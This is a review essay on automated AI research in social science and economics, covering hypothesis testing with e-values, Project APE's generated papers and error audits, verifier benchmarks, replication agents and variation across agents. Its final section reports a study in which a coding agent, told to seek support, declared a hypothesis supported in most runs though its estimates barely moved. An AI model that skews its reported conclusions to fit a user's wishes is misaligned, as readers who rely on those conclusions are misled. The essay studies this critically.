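Fresh data are often unavailable, so researchers split the data they have. They generate hypotheses from one part and test them on the other, which the agent must not see until the hypotheses are final. Liang compares this to testing an economic theory on a new data set instead of the one used to fit it. Splitting lowers statistical power. An effect with an 80% chance of detection in the full data has about a 51% chance in half of it, and in the third row of the table it has to pass a test in each half. Researchers can recover some of the lost power by using a looser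 threshold in the first half, where they are only choosing candidates to test in the second.

Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues formed and tested hypotheses without automation in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*. They drew the hypotheses from earlier research and an exploratory part of the Upworthy data, published them as a registered report, and only then tested them on more of the data.

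Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, avoids splitting the data by fixing the list of hypotheses in advance. His method uses the concepts in a sparse autoencoder already trained on other text, about 10,000 in one example, so they don't depend on the new data. It tests every concept and limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. A larger k gives the tests more power. A language model then describes only the concepts that pass. Avoiding a split is useful for surveys and experiments with a few hundred answers, where half the data would be too little to find much.

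None of these procedures removes confounding. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" would predict Republican speakers in any random half of the congressional speeches, because about 95% of each half would come from sessions with a Republican majority. Data from a different period or setting are a harder test, and the multimedia hypothesis shows how a pattern can fail it.

### Adding up evidence with e-values

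Agents also test a single hypothesis in several ways, deciding after each result whether to continue. Ordinary p-values don't account for this, so a researcher who keeps testing until a p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually succeed even if there is no effect. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, designed POPPER to deal with this problem. The system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses.

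One agent proposes a test of something the hypothesis implies, having seen the names of the variables in the data but not their values. A checker discards tests that have little bearing on the hypothesis. Another agent runs the test, and the program converts the resulting p-value into an e-value:

e = 0.5 / √p

The program converts the p-value from each test into an e-value, 0.5/√p, and accepts the hypothesis if the product of the e-values from successive tests reaches 20. If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average e-value is exactly 1. Each e-value is then like the payout on a fair $1 bet, and multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, regardless of when they stop. The threshold of 20 therefore limits false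 acceptances to 5%, and a threshold of 10 limits them to 10%.

Two tests with p-values of 0.01 give e-values of 5 each and a product of 25, which is enough. Two with p-values of 0.05 give a product of only 5. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less to be enough on its own. Any p-value above 0.25 lowers the product. In a worked example about a gene, POPPER obtained p-values of 1.0, 0.0088 and 0.00047, which give e-values of 0.5, 5.3 and 23.1. Another test produced no result. Huang and colleagues report a product of 30.78, which implies that the failed test also counted as 0.5.

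The guarantee depends on four conditions. If the main hypothesis is false, there must also be no effect in any of the tests, which is why POPPER needs its checker. Each p-value must be valid given everything the agents have already learned from the data. Suppose a test gives a p-value of 0.01 by luck, and the agent then runs nearly the same test on the same people. The second p-value will also be about 0.01, and the product will reach 25 with almost no new evidence. The decision to stop must depend only on the results so far, and the data must not have influenced the agents' training.

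To measure POPPER's error rate, Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of real data sets, which destroyed any relationship between the variables. They tested at the 10% level, so the threshold was 10 instead of 20. Of the three collections of data sets, DiscoveryBench includes sociology and economics, and the other two concern immune-system genes.

| False hypotheses accepted (target: 10%) | DiscoveryBench | Genes, interleukin-2 | Genes, interferon-gamma |
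|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| With Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER's false-positive rates were close to the target, and it accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, did worse because it assumes the tests are independent and doesn't allow for stopping early. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 23% of the false hypotheses in DiscoveryBench and 78% in the interleukin-2 collection.

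Shuffling also removes confounding, so these rates show only how often POPPER mistakes noise for an effect. In real social data, the variables in a false causal hypothesis are often correlated, and repeatedly testing a confounded correlation can increase the product. The checker is also imperfect. It rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as following strongly from the hypothesis, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

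The limit also applies to each hypothesis separately, so at the 5% level POPPER could still accept up to about 48 of the 950 false hypotheses in the earlier example. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to control the share of false discoveries across many hypotheses.

### Are the hypotheses new?

A language model's hypothesis can pass every test because it repeats a known finding from the model's training data. One of Batista and Ross's hypotheses, that focusing on positive aspects of human behaviour lowers engagement, resembles an earlier result. According to Social Media Today, an analysis of more than 105,000 variations of Upworthy headlines found that positive words reduced clicks. The two claims aren't identical, but a model trained on the earlier result could easily have generated the hypothesis.

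When Sengupta and colleagues gave ExperiGen's proposer only a description of the data's structure, without example texts, the system still found five significant hypotheses about headlines and four about reviews. With example texts as well, it found 18 and 16. The examples clearly matter, though some of the additional hypotheses may also have been familiar ones that the examples prompted the model to recall.

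Five professors rated 88% of a sample of 25 ExperiGen hypotheses about persuasion as moderately or strongly novel. However, a literature search covering all the data sets found that about 60% of the significant hypotheses had appeared in earlier peer-reviewed work on the same tasks.

In the largest study of novelty, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints, without the preprints' own hypotheses. They then asked the preprints' authors to rate the models' proposals, and 6,749 did so. Authors in social science rated the proposals as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than authors in biology, medicine or chemistry did. Authors aren't neutral judges, since they rated ideas that resembled their own as more probable and less novel, but this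 bias wouldn't by itself explain why the ratings were lowest in social science.

Every model also generated null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect, less often than the human authors did. This matters in fields where many people believe in an effect that doesn't exist, because a system that rarely generates null hypotheses is unlikely to correct that belief.

Bao and colleagues also tried to predict which of two proposals an author would rate as more novel. Standard automatic measures, including asking a language model, did about as well as chance. A model trained on the authors' ratings was right 64% of the time in social science. A system that filters its ideas with an untrained novelty score is therefore choosing almost at random.

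Some researchers try to prevent training leakage by testing models on material published after the models were trained. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark of 163 social-science cases, based on articles published in 2025 and 2026 in marketing, business and tourism journals. For each case, an agent reconstructed what was known before the study and removed the conclusions. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses, and another language model compared the proposals in pairs. Eight of the 15 models ranked above the hypothesis from the published article.

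The recent dates reduce leakage but don't rule it out, because articles often circulate as drafts long before publication and some of the models are also from 2026. The agent also worked from the finished article, so its choice of background facts may hint at the answer. More importantly, Zhong and colleagues scored the hypotheses in these cases on how well they fitted the facts, how insightful they were and how well the model justified them. They did not score novelty or check whether the hypotheses were true.

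A stronger test is to collect the data only after the hypothesis is fixed. The website experiment did this, so ExperiGen couldn't have had access to the result, although its language model may well have been trained on general advice about designing forms.

### Predicting, causing and explaining

A system's finding that a feature matters may mean that the feature predicts the outcome, that changing it would change the outcome, or that it is part of an explanation. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

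For prediction, it is enough that the pattern holds in data the system hasn't used. How much it predicts is a separate question. Liang describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the hypothesis) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

ExperiGen's hypotheses identified the more persuasive of two tweets 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 81% for a model trained specifically on such data. If 81% is close to the best achievable, the hypotheses have a completeness of about 55%, meaning they leave almost half of the possible improvement over guessing unexplained.

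Evidence of causation requires changing the feature while holding other things constant. Ludwig and Mullainathan showed volunteers criminal records with mugshots randomly altered to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. Volunteers playing the judge were more likely to detain the less well-groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. This is evidence of an effect on volunteers making imaginary decisions, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing causation for real judges is beyond the scope of their article. The alterations may also have changed other impressions, such as how wealthy the person looked.

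Headline tests have a similar limitation. Websites randomise which headline each visitor sees, so the choice of headline causes the difference in clicks. But a headline that describes a physical reaction usually differs from the alternative in other wording too, and any of these differences could be responsible. A cleaner test would compare headlines that are as similar as possible apart from the physical reaction.

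An explanation also has to state why the feature has its effect, so that researchers can predict what will happen in other settings. Judges might release well-groomed defendants because they take grooming as a sign of a steady job and home, or simply because they like them more. Giving judges reliable information about the defendant's job and home should weaken the effect in the first case but make little difference in the second. Ludwig and Mullainathan's procedure produces the hypothesis about grooming but doesn't decide between these explanations. Similarly, Batista and Ross found that multimedia helped in one setting and hurt in another, and without knowing why, an editor at a third website can't tell which to expect.

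## Can agents produce a trustworthy study from public data without researchers?

To turn a hypothesis that has passed a statistical test into a finished study, someone has to find suitable records, argue that a comparison within them separates cause from coincidence, run the analysis and write it up. In 2026 agents began doing all of this in bulk, mostly in economics, where governments publish plenty of data and many questions concern the effect of a law, a tax or a subsidy.

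The largest collection of such studies comes from Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) at the University of Zurich. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report that the project generated 1,000 papers between January and April 2026, each evaluating a policy somewhere in the world. They hope that cheap evaluations could eventually cover the many policies nobody has studied, but say that producing papers on this scale would be a bad idea if they are full of errors.

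### How APE writes a paper

According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* (2026), the agent Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, proposes questions, downloads real data from public sources, writes and runs the statistical code, drafts the paper and revises it after feedback. A group of 11 models from seven providers ranks the ideas, reviews the drafts and audits the code, and no model evaluates its own work. The lab publishes the papers with their code, earlier versions and failed attempts, so outsiders can look for mistakes. It also warns readers not to base policy on the papers.

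*An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) describes a tournament in which finished AI-generated papers compete against one another and against 43 recent human papers, nine from the *American Economic Review* and 34 from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. A language model compares two papers at a time without being told which are AI-generated. The project also swaps the papers' positions, since a model may favour whichever one it reads first.

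Zampa (2026) explains in *Following the Crowd* that the software estimates each paper's quality, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ, then ranks papers by μ − 3σ. A paper with an estimated quality of 25 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 19, while one with an estimated quality of 28 and an uncertainty of 5 scores 13. A paper therefore can't reach the top with a few lucky wins. The judge's instructions favour novel questions, credible identification strategies and frank discussion of limitations, even when the policy has no effect.

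### An assumption that no code can check

Each paper needs an identification strategy, a comparison that can stand in for a randomised experiment. One such strategy, difference-in-differences, compares how an outcome changed in places that a policy or event affected with how it changed elsewhere. According to *The Ideation Bottleneck*, 74% of APE's papers rely mainly on this strategy, compared with 24% of the human papers in the tournament.

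*AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman, 2026) presents five papers by another system, Paperwright. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, built it in August 2026 to see how far an AI could get with almost no human help. A user types in a topic, and Claude finds a question, gathers data, writes a time-stamped analysis plan, runs the analysis and drafts the paper. Simulated referees then review the draft, and the system checks every number, quotation and citation against its source.

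In one of these papers, Claude studied whether electricity prices rise after a county gets its first data centre. It used air-pollution permits to date the first data centre in 182 US counties, and compared price changes there with price changes in counties that didn't yet have one. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

estimated effect = price change in data-centre counties − price change elsewhere

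Suppose the price of a kilowatt-hour rises from 13 to 16 cents in the data-centre counties and from 12 to 14 cents elsewhere. The estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1 cent. This is correct only if prices in the data-centre counties would also have risen by 2 cents if no data centre had opened. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. When it fails, the estimate is wrong by the amount in brackets:

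estimated effect = true effect + (change the data-centre counties would have had anyway − change elsewhere)

If prices in the data-centre counties would have risen by 3 cents anyway, the true effect is zero, but if they would have risen by only 1 cent, the true effect is 2 cents. The recorded prices are the same in both cases. An agent can check whether prices in the two sets of counties moved together in earlier years, and it would be a warning if they diverged widely. But nobody can observe what would have happened later without the data centres. Also, if companies favour counties where the utility has spare capacity and prices are likely to stay low, the comparison could show no effect even if the data centres raised prices.

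Claude estimated that household prices fell by about 0.4% over the following six years, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Taken at face value, this rules out an increase of more than about 1%, or $1.50 on a monthly bill of $150. But Claude also gives a "robust" range of roughly −5% to +4.5%, which includes an increase of nearly $7 on the same bill. This range is presumably wider because it allows for some departure from the assumption of parallel trends. If so, most of the uncertainty comes from doubt about that assumption rather than from noise in the data.

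### Quality according to machine judges

Human papers won 82.9% of their match-ups in the tournament. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (April 2026) compares 912 APE papers with 41 of the human ones and attributes most of this gap to ideas rather than execution.

To isolate the idea, a language model condensed each paper's abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on thousands of past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that the idea was good enough for a leading journal. Their estimates averaged 47.1% for the human papers and 16.5% for APE's. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read each full paper and scored its execution from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

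| Criterion | APE papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification strategy | 3.69 | 4.41 |
| Statistical methods | 3.71 | 4.24 |
| Robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Data quality | 4.03 | 4.85 |
| Explanation of why the effect occurs | 3.32 | 4.20 |
| Writing | 4.58 | 4.88 |

APE's papers were about as good as the human ones on robustness checks, which follow a standard routine. They were furthest behind in explaining why an effect occurs. Only seven of the 912 beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. About a quarter of the human papers would do so if the two qualities were unrelated.

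The gap between human and APE papers was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. *The Ideation Bottleneck* adds these together and attributes 2.23/3.13, or 71%, of the total to ideas. This figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that a standard deviation counts equally on both scales, although different models produced the scores. The idea score also averages two models' ratings, while the execution score comes from one. Averaging cancels some of the noise, which tends to make a gap look larger in standard deviations. In the tournament, a paper's rank correlated more strongly with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22), though the same model judged both the tournament and execution.

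The models that scored ideas had also learned to recognise what leading journals publish, and every human paper in the comparison had appeared in one, so the scoring almost automatically favoured the human papers. APE's ideas may still be its main weakness, because a system that searches for abrupt policy changes will tend to produce questions that difference-in-differences can answer.

Zampa found another sign of conventional thinking. APE's papers did better when they resembled a lot of existing research. To measure this, Zampa converted 1.67 million economics abstracts into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and compared each tournament paper with its 100 nearest neighbours:

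literature support = average of exp((similarity − 1) / τ) over the 100 nearest abstracts

An identical abstract contributes 1 to the average. With τ = 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.37 and one at 0.7 contributes 0.05, so the measure mostly reflects very close neighbours.

Among APE's papers, one standard deviation more literature support was associated with a rating 45 points higher on Elo, the chess rating system (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). On the standard Elo scale, a 45-point advantage means winning about 56% of the time. The average human paper was rated 480 points above the average APE paper, so familiar topics make only a modest difference.

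For human papers, the estimate was 11 points, with an interval from −34 to 56. Zampa interprets the contrast as a sign that agents write better papers in crowded fields, rather than that the judge prefers familiar topics. The evidence for a contrast is weak, because there were only 41 human papers and their interval includes 45. When Zampa tested the difference directly, it was significant on the tournament's own score but not on the Elo scale.

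Researchers can at least use a machine judge to estimate roughly how experts would rate a paper. *Just Ask the Model* evaluated 60 working papers in economics and social science and reports that GPT-5 Pro's rankings agreed with human experts' rankings about as well as the experts' rankings agreed with each other. Experts often disagree, so this is a weaker result than it sounds. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, go further and conclude that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. APE's judge is a smaller, cheaper model than GPT-5 Pro, so these results may not apply to it.

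Even an excellent judge of papers can't tell from the text alone whether the findings are true. If the code accidentally dropped half the sample, the paper may read just as well as one with correct figures. To find such a mistake, someone has to compare the text with the code and the data.

### Errors in APE's papers

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an automated verifier to look for errors in all 1,000 papers. According to *The Economist*, quoted in Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026), every paper contained errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, which in some cases invalidated the main result.

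For a rough comparison with human work, *The Economist* asked Refine, a company that checks research, to examine 100 papers. Refine chose them at random from papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed each paper, and a person then looked over the serious errors. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, and one paper in ten contained at least one grave error.

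APE's rate of serious error is 8.4 times the rate for human papers, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The two teams used different verifiers, and we have no reason to think that "severe" and "grave" meant the same thing. The human papers had also survived referees, editors and revision at the most selective journals, while the audit of APE covered everything the system had produced. A fairer comparison would use ordinary working papers, including those that journals later reject.

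False alarms could also matter a great deal. Refine's reviewers raised about 42 issues per paper. If a verifier raised 42 issues in each flawless paper and had a 1% chance of wrongly rating each issue severe, about a third of flawless papers would appear to contain a severe error. Refine's human check would catch some of these mistakes, but *The Economist* mentions no similar check on the 842.

Still, 742 of those 842 papers would have to be wrongly flagged to bring APE's rate down to one in ten. Serious errors were therefore probably more common in APE's papers than in those accepted by top journals. The audit covered agents from early 2026, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

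### Testing the verifiers

The quality of an audit by a language model depends on the model, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built a benchmark for verifiers. They first wrote CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a codebook of the errors that a policy evaluation can contain. They then gave verifiers papers with planted errors and measured recall, the share of those errors that each verifier detected.

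Recall has risen quickly. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, detected around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models detected about five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest price at which a verifier could detect half the errors also fell roughly ninetyfold in a year, and combinations of mostly open-weight models were particularly good value.

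Raising a verifier's recall from five in six to 99% can greatly reduce the share of flawed papers among those it passes. Suppose 84 of 100 papers each contain one severe error, and the verifier never raises a false alarm. If it detects five in six of the errors, it will pass 14 flawed papers along with the 16 sound ones, so nearly half of the papers that pass will be flawed. With 99% recall, only about 5% of them will be.

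But the 99% figure comes from papers with a single planted error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and the audit suggests that this is common. If recall fell to 90% and a paper had ten errors, the verifier would find all ten only about 35% of the time, so an agent that corrected every error the verifier found would often leave others in the paper.

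Verifiers also output confidence scores, but these are poorly calibrated, so a laboratory can't rely on them to decide which papers a person should check. If the scores were well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 verdicts scored at 95% confidence would be right.

Researchers need to know a verifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, as well as its recall, because a program that flagged every sentence would catch every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert assess precision for the earlier Codex 5.5, but not for Codex 5.6 Sol, which had 99% recall.

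Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, because someone picked them from a known list and inserted them into an otherwise coherent paper. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a 2025 benchmark of 91 real errors that had led to corrections or retractions of 83 published papers. The best models of the time found about a fifth of them. Current models would presumably do much better, but the older models' poor results make it hard to know how much of the recent improvement on planted errors carries over to real ones.

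A smaller test from June 2026 is less encouraging than the 99% figure. Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, gave several models four published theory papers, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. With that guidance, ChatGPT Pro sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs. Four papers are too few for a reliable detection rate, and finding a gap in a proof is a different task from spotting a mismatch between a table and its code. Even so, the test suggests that a verifier's score on one kind of error is a poor predictor of its ability to find another.

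### Rebuilding studies by people

APE's agents both design and carry out studies, so their errors could come from either task. Giving agents studies that people designed isolates the errors they make in carrying them out. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had the original code, but in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the data and a description of the methods, and tested whether they could reproduce the results of 48 social science papers.

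One language model extracted the description from each paper, and another copied the results tables and blanked out the numbers. The agent then wrote new code to fill in the blanks. It was not allowed to look at the original paper or code, and automated audits searched its records for rule-breaking and for numbers it had typed in rather than calculated. The 222 tables contained 5,149 regression coefficients.

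The three best agents on this measure got the same sign as the original paper for 85% to 91% of the coefficients. The best agent overall, GPT-5.4 running in the program OpenCode, got more than 80% of them within 1.96 original standard errors of the original values. This test is fairly lenient, because a calculation on the same data ought to give the same answer. If the original coefficient was 10 with a standard error of 5, a rebuilt coefficient of 1 would count as a match, even though the original effect was significant and the rebuilt one is close to zero.

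Kohler and colleagues trace most of the discrepancies to papers that described their methods incompletely, and fewer to mistakes by the agents. GPT-5.4, which also powered the best agent, made the main diagnosis, so it may have understated the agents' mistakes. But the conclusion is believable, because a paper might say that its sample excludes "outliers" without defining them, and an agent that follows the text faithfully can then get a different number. Other researchers had already confirmed that the original code for all 48 papers reproduced the published results, so the agents could do worse on a typical paper.

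Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, worked on a much larger scale. Their system reran the data and code behind 4,452 articles in the five leading economics journals and compared the output with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, or 78%. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.)

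A discrepancy can be as trivial as a wrongly rounded number in an appendix, so an article that contains one isn't necessarily wrong. Since a machine will flag something in 78% of articles in leading economics journals, it is unsurprising that none of APE's 1,000 papers was free of errors. The number of severe errors is more informative than whether a paper contains any error at all.

Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on individual observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit, such as one person or country, changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. An article may report dozens of estimates, though, and one close to zero can easily double or change sign. The result is most worrying when the affected estimate is the article's main finding.

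For 923 articles, the system also proposed an extension that fitted the original goals and assumptions. Agents seem better suited to building on a question and an identification strategy that people have already worked out than to finding new ones.

### Claims that a verifier can't settle

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's ideal is that "anything that can be verified, should be verified". A good verifier should be able to establish whether an agent downloaded the data it cites, used the method it describes and obtained the number it reports. Other claims depend on facts outside the paper and its data. The study of data centres contains both kinds of claim.

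| Claim or assumption | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The prices come from official records | Comparing the data with those records |
| Household prices changed by −0.4 log points | Rerunning the code |
| The code does what the text describes | Reading both |
| The air permit gives the right opening date | News reports, building permits or the company |
| Prices would otherwise have followed those elsewhere | Nothing, because nobody can observe it |
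| The next data centre will have a similar effect | Data from after it opens |

A verifier can still criticise an identification strategy, for example by showing that prices in the two sets of counties were already diverging or that another policy took effect in the same year. But finding no such problem doesn't prove that the assumption holds. Economists deal with this by arguing about how companies choose sites and how regulators set prices, and by looking for other comparisons that, if wrong, would be wrong for different reasons.

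Readers also can't tell from a paper and its data how many other analyses an agent ran before choosing the one it reported, unless the agent kept a complete log. Paperwright's time-stamped plans partly guard against this problem. In another Paperwright paper, on who buys US government debt, Claude reported in full that the planned test had failed. It failed because the Treasury signals its borrowing so clearly in advance that the announcements contain little news.

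This distinction helps explain why Furman can be both enthusiastic and cautious. He told Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, that AI papers, "if done properly", are now more factually reliable than any human's. Yet his own website warns that Paperwright's papers "are not verified" and may contain mistakes. Checking every number against its source can make a paper factually reliable, in that its figures are accurate, but it doesn't make prices in one set of counties a good guide to what would have happened in another.

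### What people still decide

"Without researchers" is also a matter of degree. Furman writes that the input to Paperwright is often a single line, but his request for the data-centre paper runs to about 200 words. In it he specified the question, the counties to compare, the price source, the use of permits to date openings and the statistical methods, so he had chosen the identification strategy before Claude started. The paper is good evidence that Claude can carry out a detailed plan, but weaker evidence that it can come up with one.

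*HLER* builds human decisions into the process. Its agents examine a data set and propose questions, and a researcher picks one. The agents then run the analysis, write the paper and revise it after machine review. The researcher decides whether it is good enough to release. In tests on three data sets, 12 of 14 runs produced a reviewed manuscript without any other help.

In the main experiment, 69 of the model's 79 questions (87%) were feasible when it received a full description of the data, compared with 34 of 82 (41%) when it received only the name of the data set and a broad topic. The most common fault was asking about variables that the data set didn't contain. Providing a full description is a simple change that any automated system could adopt.

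But the experiment provides little evidence about the value of the researcher, because the two versions differed only in what the model was told about the data. Feasible also meant only that the variables existed, the design fitted the data and the software could run the analysis, so a feasible question can still lead to an untrustworthy comparison. To measure what the human checkpoints add, the developers would need to run the system with and without them and have experts assess the papers without knowing which were which.

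Such an experiment might also show where a researcher's time is best spent. Agents already rerun code well, so a researcher checking the data-centre paper would do better to find out why companies chose those 182 counties, because the whole result depends on an assumption about that choice.

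## How much do the findings depend on choices the machine makes?

In the data-centre study, Claude could have used electricity prices for businesses instead of households, given populous counties more weight, or followed prices for three years instead of six. A competent economist could defend any of these choices, and each might have changed the estimate.

Ten decisions with two options each allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 analyses. If data centres had no effect on prices and each analysis had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 51 analyses would be statistically significant on average. Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so some data sets would produce no significant results and others hundreds. Specification search, or p-hacking, means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result.

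Automation adds further choices, such as which model to use and how to word the prompt, and makes it much easier to try them all. Even a researcher who runs an agent only once has a problem, because the agent might have made different choices on a second run.

### 150 agents and one data set

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, tested how much such choices matter by giving 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent answered the same six questions about how trading had changed, choosing its own measures and methods. The agents had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's work, so differences between them could come only from the model (100 used Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Opus 4.6) and from chance in the models' replies.

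One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 measured it in shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both answers can be right, because the fund's price rose, so investors could spend more money on fewer shares. Agents that used the same measure agreed closely. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) was 10.69 percentage points across all 150 agents but at most 0.25 points within each group.

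Another question concerned the quoted spread, the gap between the lowest price at which someone is offering to sell and the highest at which someone is offering to buy. The instructions defined this measure, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen, typically by about 6.2% a year, with an interquartile range of only 0.43 percentage points. Much of the disagreement over volume therefore came from a vague question. Gao and Xiao suggest running a batch of agents before a study begins to check whether the question is specific enough. This seems worthwhile, since their whole experiment cost $1,558, including two rounds of revision.

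The agents' choice of statistical method also varied with the model. To judge whether the market had become more efficient, 87 of the 100 Sonnet agents measured how well one price movement predicted the next. All 50 Opus agents instead compared price swings over shorter and longer intervals. A researcher who chooses a model for its price or speed may therefore unknowingly influence which method the analysis uses.

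All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's study fitted a trend line over time. Only 35% of the 164 human teams in the earlier study they used as a template did so, while 58% calculated relative changes from one period to the next. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different data and shared only one question. Gao and Xiao's instructions may also have encouraged trend lines. But the comparison shows that agents may differ little because they share a habit. Gao and Xiao argue that people would disagree at least as much as the agents did. This is plausible but untested, since no human teams answered the same six questions.

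### Peer review and imitation

Two AI reviewers, one running on each model, then scored and criticized every report, and the agents revised their work. About 44% of the agents changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year, yet the spread of estimates hardly changed. Each agent received different criticisms, and about as many agents moved away from the typical answer as towards it.

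Finally, every agent received the five highest-scoring reports and could revise again. The table gives the interquartile range at each stage, in percentage points per year.

| Question | First attempt | After review | After seeing the top reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread (dealers' gross profit) | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
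| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Price swings within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact (how far trades move prices) | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

Gao and Xiao's headline result is that the top reports reduced the spread in estimates by 80–99%, but this applies only to groups of agents that used the same measure and converged. Across all agents, the spread narrowed for three questions, stayed the same for one and widened for two. Some of the reductions also come from comparing different sets of agents. Among agents that counted dollars traded, the spread fell by 97%, but there were 90 such agents at the start and 45 at the end. Only four were in both groups, and the spread among those four grew.

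Where the spread narrowed, it was because the agents had all seen the same top five reports and copied them. Four of the five reports measured price impact the same way, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched to match them. For trading volume, the reports differed in what they counted, and 136 of the 150 agents changed their measure, including 78 that switched from dollars to shares and 41 that switched from shares to dollars. The records had not changed, so an agent with a good reason to count dollars had no new reason to count shares.

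Agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that the analysts could have made different mistakes. Suppose each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

If the errors are independent, averaging 150 estimates cuts the variance to 1/150 of σ², the variance of a single estimate. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to about half of σ², the same as averaging two independent estimates. Copying pushes the correlation towards 1, and at 1 the average of 150 agents' estimates is no more precise than one agent's estimate.

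All the agents may have shared some errors from the start. Two of the six questions require sorting trades by whether the buyer or the seller initiated them. The usual sorting method is known to work poorly for a fund that trades as fast as SPY, and no agent checked its accuracy. The reviewers may also have favoured certain methods when they scored the reports, in which case the agents converged on the reviewers' preferences. Gao and Xiao acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

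### Telling an agent what to find

Gao and Xiao's agents had no reason to prefer one answer to another, but users often do. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst who cannot find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. The second failure is likely when an agent's input reveals which answer its user wants.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). The agents used international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the study 20 times under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, and another cast the agent as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher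 immigration laws. The third told the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

The stated belief changed which methods the agents used but had almost no effect on what they found. For both agents, the average estimated effect of immigration went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance. The human teams with anti-immigration views averaged an estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for teams with neutral views.

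The instruction to seek support had a much larger effect, but mainly on one agent's verdicts. A negative estimate favours the hypothesis.

| | Neutral prompt | Told to seek support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: share of estimates significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs declaring support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: share of estimates significantly negative | 23.4% | 24.7% |
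| Codex: runs declaring support | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's regressions differed little between the two prompts, but someone who read only its conclusions would have thought the evidence had become overwhelming. The estimates may also have shifted a little, since 20 runs are too few to rule out a real increase of several points.

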